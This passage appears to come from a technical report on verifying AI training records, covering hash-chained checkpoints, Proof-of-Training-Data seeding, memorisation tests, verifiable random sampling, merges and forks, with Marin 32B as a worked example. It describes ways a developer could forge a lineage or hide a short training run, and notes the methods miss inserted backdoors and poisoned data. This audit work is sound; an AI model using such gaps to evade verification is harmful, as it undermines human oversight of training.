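The computers committed to some of the model's internal values every 32 tokens (short pieces of text) to show that they had used the right model. A trusted checker then recomputed those values by processing the finished answer in one pass, which can be up to 100 times as fast as writing it. The commitments slowed the writing by about 1%. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced the method, which tolerates differences between GPUs and, in that paper's tests, detected every change of model, prompt or number format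 without a false alarm. Jaghouar and colleagues also looked for signs that a smaller model had written the text, because the larger model could process that text afterwards and produce valid commitments.

These checks protected the trainer from dishonest volunteers. A lineage audit examines the trainer, so a verifier would also have to re-run the updates, which *INTELLECT-2* left to trusted machines, and the grading, which it left to the volunteers. Checking the answers may take the least compute. At the best speed reported, a verifier could check every answer with about 1% of the compute used to write them, whereas re-running every update would take as much compute as the original updates did.

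## When a consistent chain is still false

Re-running a segment shows whether the recorded training leads from one checkpoint to the next, but not whether the model was actually trained that way. A record can have matching digests, no gaps and segments that all reproduce, and still describe training that didn't take place.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi and colleagues set two conditions that a training transcript must meet:

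- **Faithfulness:** the checkpoints really follow from the declared data and settings. If they don't, the verifier should be able to detect it.
- **Uniqueness:** no other declared history would lead to the same weights. The developer must be unable to find a second dataset and settings that would honestly produce the finished model, even with a lot of time to look.

In the running example, F was fine-tuned from H. Declaring E as the starting checkpoint instead breaks faithfulness, because training E on the declared data wouldn't produce F.

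The simplest way to violate uniqueness is to declare the finished model as its own starting point. Choi and colleagues write this as $W_0 = W^*$ with no training steps, where $W_0$ is the declared start and $W^*$ the finished weights. Shavit gives a similar example, in which a developer claims that weights captured from a chip are just the random initialisation.

Suppose the developer submits a zero-step record for F. The start and end digests are equal, the continuity rule holds, and the last digest matches F. Re-running zero steps reproduces the result. Every check passes, even though the record leaves out everything between A and F.

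Verifying digests doesn't show that the developer carried out the training correctly either, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges about its own hash-chained ledger.

An audit must also withstand a more determined adversary than an ownership dispute does. Proof-of-Learning needed to stop only forgers who spend less computation than the original run took, whereas Shavit considers a developer willing to pay double the cost of a run to hide a violation. Researchers have defeated early Proof-of-Learning schemes with constructed records, so later designs leave the developer fewer choices.

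### Deriving the start and the data order from a seed

In the protocol that Choi and colleagues propose, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, the developer can't freely choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer first fixes the dataset, then hashes it to get a random seed:

$$s = H(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, and $r$ is a 32-bit number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two publicly known generators turn $s$ into the starting weights and the data order. The examples at the end of that order are held out of training, so the developer doesn't choose the held-out data either.

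A verifier who has the digests of the examples can recompute the seed and check that it gives the declared start and order. Changing a single bit of one example changes the seed, which then gives an unrelated start and order.

#### What the seeded start rules out

The seeded start rules out the $W_0 = W^*$ history, because the finished weights won't match the generator's output. Shavit proposes the seeded start because it stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly initialized where the previous one ended. The statistical test in Proof-of-Learning checks only whether the starting weights look random, and Choi and colleagues consider such tests loose enough for a dishonest developer to exploit.

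A developer might still search for a seed from which honest training on some other dataset would produce the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this search is hopeless for most neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. A layer with $b$ units has $b!$ such arrangements, which for 1,000 units is about $4 \times 10^{2567}$.

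Random initialisation is equally likely to produce any of these arrangements. Rearranging the starting weights rearranges the finished weights in the same way, so training is equally likely to end in any of them. Training from a randomly chosen seed therefore has almost no chance of ending at the one arrangement in $W^*$.

The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work to establish. It fails for linear models, where training leads to roughly the same solution from any starting point.

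The seeded start also applies only to training from scratch, not to a fine-tuning run that begins from an existing model.

#### What the fixed data order rules out

The fixed order prevents the developer from selecting or arranging data to suit particular weights, because they have to settle every example before knowing what the weights will be when training reaches it.

Developers often add new data between stages. Choi and colleagues allow for this by deriving a new seed from each new dataset, provided the dataset is large enough that the developer can't search through its possible orders. In the seven-node example, mid-training and fine-tuning would each get a seed for their data order, and the continuity rule would fix their starting weights. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because its data doesn't exist in advance.

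In Shavit's proposal, chips save hashes of the weights at random moments. The chips could also log a hash of the settings and training batches before the run. The developer doesn't know at that point which weights the chips will capture, so it can't prepare a false history that ends at those weights.

A seed is useful only if both parties get the same numbers from it. In the experiments for *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, sharing PyTorch's random seed gave the trainer and auditor the same batch order and starting weights. But other random draws could differ, since five types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical arrays of random integers only up to 40,960 entries. A large model needs far larger arrays for operations such as dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training.

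### Randomness the developer doesn't control

The developer still picks $r$ and can also change the dataset slightly to get a new seed. Using a random value that nobody knows until after the commitment would remove that freedom.

One public source of such values is NIST's beacon, which releases 512 random bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) explains that a verifier can XOR the beacon's output with other sources, and the result is random as long as at least one of them is. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the training seed is a hash of the previous block of a public ledger and the developer's identity. Two developers therefore get different seeds for the same task, so neither can pass off the other's training as its own.

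Outside randomness can also select the training batches. In the fine-tuning protocol of Akgül and colleagues, the developer commits to the data and the initial model, and a shared public seed then determines each batch, so the verifier can recompute the selection. In a private version, the developer hides which examples were used but proves that they came from the committed dataset.

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a verifiable random function, which produces random values with a proof that they are correct, to restrict which training batches a developer can use when proving that it retrained a model without certain data. They calculate that when one of 1,024 examples is removed, a developer who can choose freely has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches of ten, compared with only the 103 that the function selects for each epoch.

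#### Repeated draws

The verifier's choice of segments to re-run needs the same protection. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a protocol called NoCherry for sampling any committed set of items. The developer first registers its commitment with several independent servers. A public beacon emits a value every three seconds, and a value generated after registration determines the sample.

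A commitment could reach the servers at slightly different times and get a different draw from each. To prevent this, the developer names the beacon round in the commitment, and any server that receives it too late must reject it. In 630 trials, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round.

A dishonest developer could still register several versions of the same record and reveal only one whose random sample misses the false segments. If each sample catches a false record with probability $P$, the chance of escaping with $g$ versions is $1 - P^g$. For the run with 100 false segments out of 1,000, a sample of 29 segments has a 95.5% chance of including a false one, so registering five versions would raise the developer's chance of escaping from 4.5% to about 21%.

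Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier agree on a name for the audit in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, so a second version can't collect all the required receipts if at least one server is honest. After the draw, the verifier asks the servers directly which commitment they hold. The audit fails unless the developer completes it for that commitment, so the developer gains nothing by abandoning a bad draw.

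The protocol guarantees a fair sample of the committed items, but not that the developer committed everything.

### The memorisation test

Seeds and fixed orders limit which histories a developer can declare. The verifier also needs to know whether the checkpoints follow the declared history, and re-running every segment takes too much compute. Choi and colleagues found a source of evidence that requires less. A language model fits the data it has just seen better than held-out data, and this advantage fades as training continues, so each checkpoint carries a trace of its latest segment.

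They measure the effect for one example $d$ and one checkpoint $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

with both losses computed at $W$. A higher value means that the model fits $d$ better relative to data it has never seen. The test uses the change in this value over segment $i$:

$$\Delta(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98 during a segment, while the loss on one of the segment's examples falls from 3.10 to 3.03. For that example, $M$ rises from −0.10 to −0.05, so $\Delta$ is 0.05. An example that improved only as much as the held-out average would have a $\Delta$ of zero.

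The verifier applies the test to every segment:

1. It recomputes the data order from the seed, to find out which examples belong to the segment and which are held out.
2. It picks about 1% of the segment's examples at random and computes their losses at the checkpoints before and after the segment. It does the same for a sample of held-out examples.
3. It calculates $\Delta$ for the segment's examples and counts how many exceed the median for examples from the whole training set.
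4. If the declared segment has nothing to do with the checkpoint, each example has a 50% chance of exceeding the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of such a high count by chance is about 0.2%, so the verifier can conclude that the segment matches.

Because this comparison shows only which segment an example belongs to, the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

The same losses give an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier sets a threshold on $\Delta$ that, say, 10% of held-out examples fall below. Skipped examples should resemble held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If the developer skipped a share $\kappa$ of the segment, at least $0.1\kappa$ of the segment's examples should fall below the threshold. If only 2% do, $\kappa$ can be at most $0.02/0.1$, or 20%.

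#### From the test to an audit

In the full protocol, the verifier also looks for jumps in the held-out loss and for segments in which the weights moved an unusual distance. It re-runs every segment that fails one of these checks, plus a few chosen at random. The random ones matter because a falsehood present in every segment would not make any one segment stand out.

Shavit points out that the developer has to commit to its record without knowing which tests the verifier will use. This gives the verifier an advantage, because it can keep some tests secret, as international nuclear inspectors do.

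### What the tests detected

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 (124 million weights) for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also tested published checkpoints from three Pythia models (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights), for which the developer, EleutherAI, had released the exact data order. On average, the memorisation effect for a segment of training data was strongest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it.

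They then simulated several kinds of false record with GPT-2:

| Falsehood | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some checkpoints didn't come from training | The usual trace was missing, even with a 1% sample | None needed |
| The record switches from one run to another | Traces of earlier segments stopped abruptly at the switch | Unusually large weight change |
| The developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The upper limit rose with the share skipped | A re-run can confirm it |
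| The developer added 50% more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more data in the form of code | No difference | Unusually large weight change; a re-run didn't match |

The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for audits of frontier models, though the largest model tested had only a billion weights. The effect weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. For the smallest Pythia model, the values for matching and held-out data largely overlapped over the last 18 checkpoints, and the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful. For the largest model, the effect was still clear at the end of training.

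#### Added cost

The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses for four samples, each 1% of the segment's size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training update, so the total is $4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. Re-running 29 segments of a run with 1,000 equal segments would add another 2.9%.

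The developer also has to give the verifier its training data, weights and code. Shavit suggests that it could hand over only hashes at first, then later load the data onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Choi and colleagues leave for future work a method for verifiers without suitable hardware. The developer would repeat a chosen segment of training and save checkpoints closer together, and the two sides would keep subdividing the segment until the remaining piece was small enough for the verifier to check.

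### Small amounts of added data

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier can compute losses only for examples it has. Large additions may show up as an unusual change in the weights, and additions spread through much of the run are likely to affect a segment that the verifier re-runs. But Choi and colleagues concede that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. They also say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

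A short period of hidden reinforcement learning is this kind of addition. In the running example, the developer did fine-tune on the declared data, so F would show normal memorisation of that data and pass the test. The distance between E and F would look suspicious only if the hidden training had moved the weights far. Otherwise, the verifier would have to re-run that segment to find the discrepancy.

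Liu and Sharma later used this test as a baseline for *Training Witnesses*, the system that records every update and replays about 1% of them. When they altered the training data, the memorisation-based test couldn't reliably detect additions, but *Training Witnesses* could if enough data had been added to poison a model.

The result confirms the weakness that Choi and colleagues had described, but the methods it compares have different requirements. *Training Witnesses* needs a trusted program running throughout training, while a verifier can run the memorisation test afterwards on saved checkpoints. Neither method reliably catches a short hidden run. *Training Witnesses* would still benefit from a seeded start, because it leaves the verifier to inspect the starting state.

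### Which check detects which falsehood

| Check | Falsehood it detects | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Digest continuity | Altered or reordered records, and gaps between one segment's end and the next one's start | Invented checkpoints with correct digests; a finished model declared as its own start |
| Seed commitment | Trained weights declared as a random start | False segments later in the run; an undisclosed history behind a parent model |
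| Data-order commitment | Data selected or arranged to suit weights the developer already had | Undeclared data used alongside the declared data |
| Memorisation test | Checkpoints that don't come from the declared segment, and skipped data | Added data |
| Re-running | Any mismatch larger than the tolerance in a segment the verifier re-runs, including the effect of added data | False segments outside the sample; a false history that really does lead to the same weights |

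## Gaps, forks, merges and re-initialised branches in the record

Engineers delete old checkpoints, go back to earlier ones, average several together and sometimes change a model's architecture halfway through a run. Each of these leaves an irregularity in the lineage graph that a hidden run could also leave, so an auditor has to find out what caused it.

### Gaps

A gap can appear as a missing parent checkpoint, a step or token count that increases by more than the recorded training accounts for, or a digest that doesn't match.

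Routine deletion is one innocent cause of gaps. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, saved a permanent checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. It saved temporary checkpoints much more often but deleted them as newer ones arrived. The team also raised the batch size from 4.2 million tokens to 12.6 million and later 16.8 million, so 20,000 steps covered 84 billion tokens early in the run and 336 billion at the end. An auditor who expected a steady number of tokens between checkpoints would see a jump caused only by the change in batch size.

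Deleting a checkpoint doesn't have to break the chain. If the developer hashes each temporary checkpoint before deleting it, the auditor can restart training from the last surviving one and, where training repeats exactly, confirm that the re-run produces checkpoints with the recorded digests. The auditor should ask for those digests and for the deletion policy, and check that the missing checkpoints are the ones the policy allowed the developer to delete. Even one missing checkpoint that should have been kept is more suspicious than many deleted under the policy.

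Privacy settings can also leave a gap. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")*, a public page about part of the 8B run, has a "Lineage Runs" section that contains only a notice that the runs belong to a private project and can't be shown. Marin published a long account of the same training elsewhere, so there is little reason to suspect concealment. But an outsider can't tell from this page which runs it once listed, and an auditor would need access to the private project to find out.

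According to the same page, the final run starts from a slightly earlier checkpoint because an engineer had spoiled the previous attempt. In a lineage graph, the step count would go backwards at that point. Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, a page about a later stage, has the same note word for word. Either the team made two such restarts or someone copied the text from the older page. The digest of each run's starting checkpoint would show which happened.

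### Labels attached to the wrong weights

Hash comparisons of public checkpoints have revealed several breaks in their recorded lineage. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied more than 780 checkpoints and compared some of their hashes. According to its description, the final base version of OLMo 2's smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, came from the third of several mid-training runs. But the weights on the repository's main branch, which users download by default, don't match that run's last checkpoint.

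*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that the released base model's weights also differ from those at the end of pre-training and at the ends of two other mid-training runs. The model therefore has no confirmed parent. According to Yahia and colleagues, the Allen Institute trained its instruction-following version from the last mid-training checkpoint, so the released base model isn't that version's parent.

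An unrecorded merge, a conversion at different precision or a slightly different stopping point could each explain this. To tell them apart, an auditor would ask for the export program and the digest of the checkpoint it read. Comparing the weights would also help, because a change of precision should leave every weight within rounding error of its value in the parent checkpoint.

The main branch of the 13-billion-parameter model has the opposite problem, because its weights match those of two other branches. One is labelled as step 223,000 of pre-training and the other as step 4,000 of a mid-training run, so at least one label must be wrong. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's account of these models, describes the final 13B model as the average of four mid-training checkpoints, which fits neither label. On Hugging Face, a new branch normally starts as a copy of the main one,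 so a failed upload could have left the main weights under the wrong label. Anyone who has the four checkpoints can average them and check whether the result matches the main branch.

Three early checkpoints of the same model, from steps 4,000, 6,000 and 11,000, perform as if untrained, while those around them perform normally. A faulty export is much more likely than the literal reading of the record, in which a developer wiped the model and restored it three times in 7,000 steps. An auditor could confirm this by re-running the training from an earlier sound checkpoint through the affected steps.

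Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar fault in Pythia-2.8B, where differently labelled checkpoints held identical weights. The study required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash before any experiment could use it. This check is a sensible first step for an audit too, because it takes little computation and can find errors that would waste a compute-intensive re-run.

A file's size is a much weaker check. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a family of four models, each larger one grown from a smaller one. To confirm the identity of the first three releases, the developers compared the sizes of their local checkpoints with the parameter counts on Hugging Face, which agreed to within 0.004%. This comparison would detect a checkpoint from the wrong model, but not one from the wrong step of the same run, since all of a run's checkpoints are about the same size.

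### Forks

A fork appears in the graph as one checkpoint with several children. Most forks are experiments. Marin describes its final 8B model as the product of "a single linear run", but the team also branched off short runs to test datasets. It branched off two longer runs, Raccoon and Spoonbill, to make the model easier to fine-tune.

In Raccoon, the training loss slowly rose, and neither resetting the optimizer nor removing weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) stopped it. In Spoonbill, the team traced the problem to growing weights in the output layer and fixed it with a small penalty, which it then used in the final stage of the released model. A lineage graph would not show this influence, because it records only where weights went, and none went from Spoonbill to the release.

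A developer can also release one checkpoint of a model and continue training from another. *Reversible Foundations* records the two separately for each model. While the main run of the 5-billion-parameter model continued to step 101,000, the developers experimented on a copy from step 88,981 to decide how to enlarge the model. They then grew the next model from step 101,000. They trained their largest model, with 120 billion parameters, to step 5,184 but released the checkpoint from step 5,161, which left the last 23 steps as a dead branch.

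For every branch, an auditor should ask for the training objective, the data, the last checkpoint's digest and the reason the branch ended. The auditor should then start at the released model, follow every parent link back to the beginning, and mark each checkpoint on the way. If the links are accurate, an unmarked branch contributed no weights to the release. A developer could therefore declare a reinforcement-learning experiment and still truthfully claim that the released weights didn't descend from it. The auditor should also ask whether the branch's outputs were used to train the release, since distillation leaves no parent link between the two models.

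### Merges and their recipes

A merged checkpoint has several parents, and the auditor has to trace all of them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes two independent mid-training runs on separate sets of 100 billion tokens, which the developers merged before training the model to handle longer texts. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) combines checkpoints from three more varied runs: a baseline, one with the data in a different order, and one with different hyperparameters. In its tests, the merged model performed better than the best merge of checkpoints from any one run.

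A parent's training affects the merged model in proportion to that parent's coefficient. If reinforcement learning shifted one of six parents by $\Delta$ and the developer averaged all six equally, the merged weights would shift by $\Delta/6$. A declaration that the merged model's history included no reinforcement learning would then be false, even though five of the six parents had none.

A merge record needs the parents' digests, their coefficients, the tensors involved and the arithmetic. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) shows why a short description isn't enough. The released base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, spaced 25 steps apart, under a scheme called $1-\sqrt{\cdot}$ that gives newer checkpoints more weight.

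*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) defines this scheme using each checkpoint's age, scaled so that the newest has age 0 and the oldest has age 1. A checkpoint of age $a$ gets a weight proportional to $1-\sqrt{a}$, so the oldest gets none, and an average of six checkpoints uses only five. A program that instead divided the ages by six, the number of checkpoints, would also fit the scheme's name but would give the oldest about 3% of the total weight.

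| Coefficients, oldest to newest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $1-\sqrt{a}$, oldest has age 1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.163 | 0.246 | 0.444 |
| $1-\sqrt{a}$, oldest has age 5/6 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.114 | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.388 |

The precision of the stored parents also matters. Suppose a weight is 1.003 in one parent and 1.005 in the other, both stored in 32 bits. Their average is 1.004, which rounds to 1.0078 in BF16. A verifier who has only BF16 copies of the parents would average 1 and 1.0078 instead. That result is exactly halfway between two BF16 values, and the usual rule rounds it down to 1. The verifier would get the wrong digest even though the recipe was reported truthfully.

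With the right parents and a full recipe, the check is exact:

1. Hash each parent and compare it with the end state in that parent's record.
2. Multiply the parents by their coefficients and add them in the declared order and precision.
3. Apply any declared conversion. A.X K2's released weights are 8-bit numbers in blocks of 128 by 128, for example.
4. Hash the result and compare it with the released model.

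Recomputing the merge needs no sampling, and no tolerance for numerical differences if the arithmetic is repeatable. Even for A.X K2, it takes only about 8 trillion arithmetic operations, or roughly a second on one modern GPU. Reading the parents takes longer, because six sets of weights at 32 bits per weight total 16.5 TB. The developer has to keep all six. A matching digest shows only that the developer combined them as declared, so each parent's own history still needs checking.

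Some merged checkpoints have no descendants. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports merges that the developers evaluated but didn't adopt, because none was uniformly better than the checkpoint they already had. These merges included the weights but no optimizer state. If a developer trains further from such a merge, the optimizer has to start afresh or take its state from somewhere else. An auditor should expect a break in the optimizer state there and ask where the new state came from.

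### Running averages

Some training programs also keep a running average of the weights, which they update at every step:

$$\bar w_t = \beta\, \bar w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, w_t$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after step $t$ and $\bar w_t$ denotes the average. The average changes more smoothly than the weights and often performs better, so developers use it to evaluate the model and may release it. Its digest does not match that of any training state, so a released average would appear to have no parent in a graph that contained only training states.

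*Model Merging* (2026) treats a running average as a merge of successive checkpoints. Such a merge is hard to audit because it has so many parents. With $\beta = 0.995$, the value Marin used, half of the average comes from the latest 138 steps and 99.3% from the latest 1,000. Marin kept permanent checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, so an auditor could not rebuild the average from those alone.

The practical solution is to save the running average in each full checkpoint with its own digest, as with the optimizer state. A verifier can then re-run a segment, update the average at each step and check both the weights and the average. An average over saved checkpoints is simpler to verify. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* computes one afterwards from 25 stored checkpoints, and a verifier could recompute it directly from the files.

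A mistake in implementing the averaging formula can also make an honest record fail verification. An engineer at Marin at first swapped the two coefficients, so the newest state counted for 99.5% instead of 0.5% and the average barely differed from the current weights. A verifier who used the declared formula would have computed a different average and found a mismatch, even though the training was as described.

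### Re-initialised weights and optimizer state

When a developer adds or replaces part of a model, the new tensors have no ancestor. Late in pre-training, SK Telecom added an indexer, a small component that picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for the model to attend to. At first it trained only the indexer and froze everything else. Tensor digests make the freeze easy to check, because every other tensor should have the same digest before and after this step. SK Telecom trained the indexer again briefly at the start of fine-tuning, then froze it, so its digests should stay the same through the main fine-tuning stage and all the reinforcement learning.

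The continuity rule doesn't apply to new tensors. The auditor should ask for a list of them and check their initial values the same way as a run's random initialization, by regenerating them from the declared seed or rule. All other tensors must still match the parent.

A restarted optimizer leaves less visible evidence, since the weights don't change at the restart. The cause may be a bug. *The Optimizer State Bug* (Robin, 2026) describes a small developer's run that stopped at step 8,500 for maintenance. When the run resumed, the program loaded the weights but not the optimizer state. It didn't crash or report an error, but the omission damaged the model.

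In a full hash chain, the weights would match across that restart, but the optimizer state wouldn't. The running averages in a fresh Adam optimizer are all zeros, so a verifier can compute their digest in advance and recognise it. Re-running the next segment with those averages set to zero would then confirm that the optimizer was reset. This check requires the record to contain a hash of what is in memory after loading. If the program hashed the saved file instead, a bug like this one would leave the chain unbroken, and only a re-run would expose the problem.

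### Marin 32B as a worked example

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model has most of these irregularities, and its developers describe them in unusual detail. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin's system logs hyperparameters, code versions, datasets, metrics and outputs for every step of an experiment. Marin also published a retrospective on the run, which gives this history:

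| Branch | Starts at step | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | Llama-style architecture | Sudden jumps in the loss, too severe to continue by step 80,000 |
| Rebuilt optimizer | 80,000 | New optimizer state, same weights | Stable for a few thousand steps, then abandoned |
| Muon | 80,000 | A different optimizer, same weights | Loss eventually rose; abandoned |
| QK-Norm | 80,000 | Extra normalisation weights | Jumps disappeared; continued to step 160,000 |
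| Bison | 160,000 | Final stage with selected data | Completed at step 192,000, then abandoned |
| Mantis | 160,000 | Final stage with cleaner data and a better shuffle | Released at step 192,000 |

#### The fork at step 80,000

The three children of the 80,000-step checkpoint would look different in a lineage graph. The rebuilt-optimizer and Muon branches began with exactly their parent's weights, so only digests of the optimizer state would distinguish their starting points. The team copied a history of update sizes from the last good checkpoint into the rebuilt state, so an auditor would ask for that checkpoint too.

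The successful branch added QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys that the attention layers compare. This added two tensors of 128 weights to each of the model's 64 layers. Together, the 128 new tensors hold about 16,000 of the model's 32 billion weights, which leaves little room to hide previous training. All the other tensors should match the parent. Marin kept the existing optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again, according to its log from the time. The loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps.

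There may have been a fourth child, because the heading above the Muon experiment in Marin's retrospective gives two experiment numbers, 1380 and 1388, but the text describes only 1380. The earlier log also mentions an attempt to skip the step that had caused the trouble. An auditor would ask for the starting and final digests of both 1388 and the attempt to skip the step.

#### Checking the token count

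Marin gives the total training behind the released model as 6.437 trillion tokens: 2.679 trillion for the baseline, 2.684 trillion with QK-Norm and 1.074 trillion for Mantis. An auditor can recompute this from the step counts and batch sizes. Each training example was 4,096 tokens long, and each batch had 8,192 examples, except for a period when the available chips required 7,680.

| Steps | Number of steps | Tokens per step | Tokens (trillions) |
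|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18,500 | 18,500 | 33,554,432 | 0.621 |
| 18,500 to 21,010 | 2,510 | 31,457,280 | 0.079 |
| 21,010 to 80,000 | 58,990 | 33,554,432 | 1.979 |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | 80,000 | 33,554,432 | 2.684 |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | 32,000 | 33,554,432 | 1.074 |
| Total | 192,000 | | 6.437 |

The total agrees. Without the smaller batches, the auditor would have found about 5 billion tokens missing.

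The figures for the failed repairs are less consistent. The retrospective lists roughly steps 80,000 to 82,000 and 0.02 trillion tokens, but at the usual batch size 2,000 steps would use 0.067 trillion tokens, and there were at least two such branches. Marin marks both numbers as approximate and leaves these tokens out of the total, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the released model's token count. Exact records for each branch would resolve it.

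#### Settings changed during the run

The configuration changed many times even where the graph shows a plain line. The team moved the run from four groups of TPUs (Google's AI chips) to three at step 18,500, then to a different type of TPU at step 21,010, so an exact re-run might need both types. Around step 56,400, the team reduced the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. At step 72,233, it added a filter that limited unusually large updates. Around step 174,000, it added Python code to Mantis's training data.

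The team also switched the update filter off by accident from about step 74,000 to step 80,000. A chain that included a digest of the configuration actually used would have shown the change at once. If Marin had instead declared that the filter was on throughout, re-runs of those segments could have failed, making an honest mistake look like a false record.

#### Bison and Mantis

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Bison scored about 22 points below the weakest model in Marin's comparison. The team found that the training data included GSM8K's test questions. It had changed its data preparation to exclude the file containing them, but the cluster still held an older copy. The leak lowered the score because the copied answers lacked the calculation tags used in the standard test, so the tagged versions differed from the text the model had been trained on.

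Bison also had a shuffling problem. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out data stayed steady. Marin had computed the data order by stepping through the examples at a fixed interval, which can put related examples together. For Mantis, the team returned to step 160,000, shuffled the data more thoroughly and replaced the contaminated mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

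Mantis belongs to issue 1581 in Marin's project tracker, but its experiment name begins with 1529, Bison's issue number. An auditor relying on names alone could therefore conclude that Mantis descends from Bison. The starting digest would show that Mantis instead descends from the 160,000-step checkpoint.

#### What each kind of record would reveal

Suppose Marin had kept a full hash chain for every branch. An auditor's knowledge would depend on how much of it Marin handed over:

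| Fact | Released weights alone | Final chain alone | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has QK-Norm weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marin added them at step 80,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Batch size, filters and data changed during training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other repairs failed before QK-Norm | No | No | Yes |
| An abandoned branch trained on GSM8K test questions | No | No | Yes |

The released weights contain the QK-Norm tensors, but nothing in the tensors' names shows that Marin added them partway through training. In *Recommended vLLM setting?*, davidheineman reported that the model wouldn't load because its settings file described a Llama model and the software didn't expect the extra tensors. Marin corrected the file without changing the weights.

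The final chain would show an unexplained change of architecture at step 80,000 and new data from step 160,000. The total would come to 6.437 trillion tokens, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect that Bison existed.

The whole graph would help to show that Mantis, the released model, doesn't share Bison's contamination. Marin publishes the two models' scores side by side on the model's page, so a reader who learns about the contamination might reasonably wonder whether Mantis has it too. The parent links go from Mantis back through steps 160,000 and 80,000 to the random start, without passing through Bison. The pre-training mixture before the fork didn't include the contaminated mathematics collection either. Re-running Mantis's first segment from the 160,000-step checkpoint would test the link between that checkpoint and Mantis.

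That rules out only this particular file as a source of contamination in Mantis. Marin acknowledges that test questions also occur in large public datasets, including Nemotron-CC, which makes up most of the 32B model's training data. The problem found in Bison may also affect the older 8B model, whose final stage used mathematics data from the same collection, including GSM8K. An auditor should ask whether the copy used in that run contained the test file.

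Records of the abandoned branches also help account for computing power. Bison and the failed repairs used about 15% of all the tokens in the 32B project's reported training. If Marin had disclosed only the final chain, an auditor would have found chip use that the chain didn't explain. With records for each branch, the auditor could check what the computing power was used for, including whether any went into reinforcement learning.

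## Checking declared parentage against the weights

A model's weights contain evidence of its parentage that doesn't depend on the developer's records. If two models are public, anyone can compare their weights to test whether one could descend from the other.

### Why related models have similar weights

Cosine similarity is the simplest way to compare two models of the same shape. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes

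$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical models score 1. Models that started from separate random weights score close to 0 because the positive and negative products in the numerator nearly cancel. For $n$ unrelated random numbers, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.001 for half a million weights.

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them very little. According to *modelDNA*, Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, so fine-tuning changed the weights by about 2% of their overall size. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B has a similarity of 0.998 with the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scores 0.003.

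Longer training moves the weights further but doesn't erase the starting point. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain this by noting that some changes to the weights, such as rotating all of a model's internal representations together, don't affect its output. The training loss doesn't change in those directions, so the gradient has no component along them and training leaves the model's position there roughly as it was at initialisation. The argument isn't exact for Adam, but they found it held well in practice.

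They also trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly matching weights despite different training data, while models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when trained on the same data. Similar weights are therefore evidence of a shared starting point, which could be a common ancestor or just a common seed. Cosine similarity doesn't show which model came first, because it is the same in both directions.

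### Standard deviations and singular values

Cosine similarity works only if both models' weights are in the same order, and even an ordinary file conversion can change that order. The program that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders the rows of some attention matrices. *modelDNA* has to reverse this reordering before comparing the weights.

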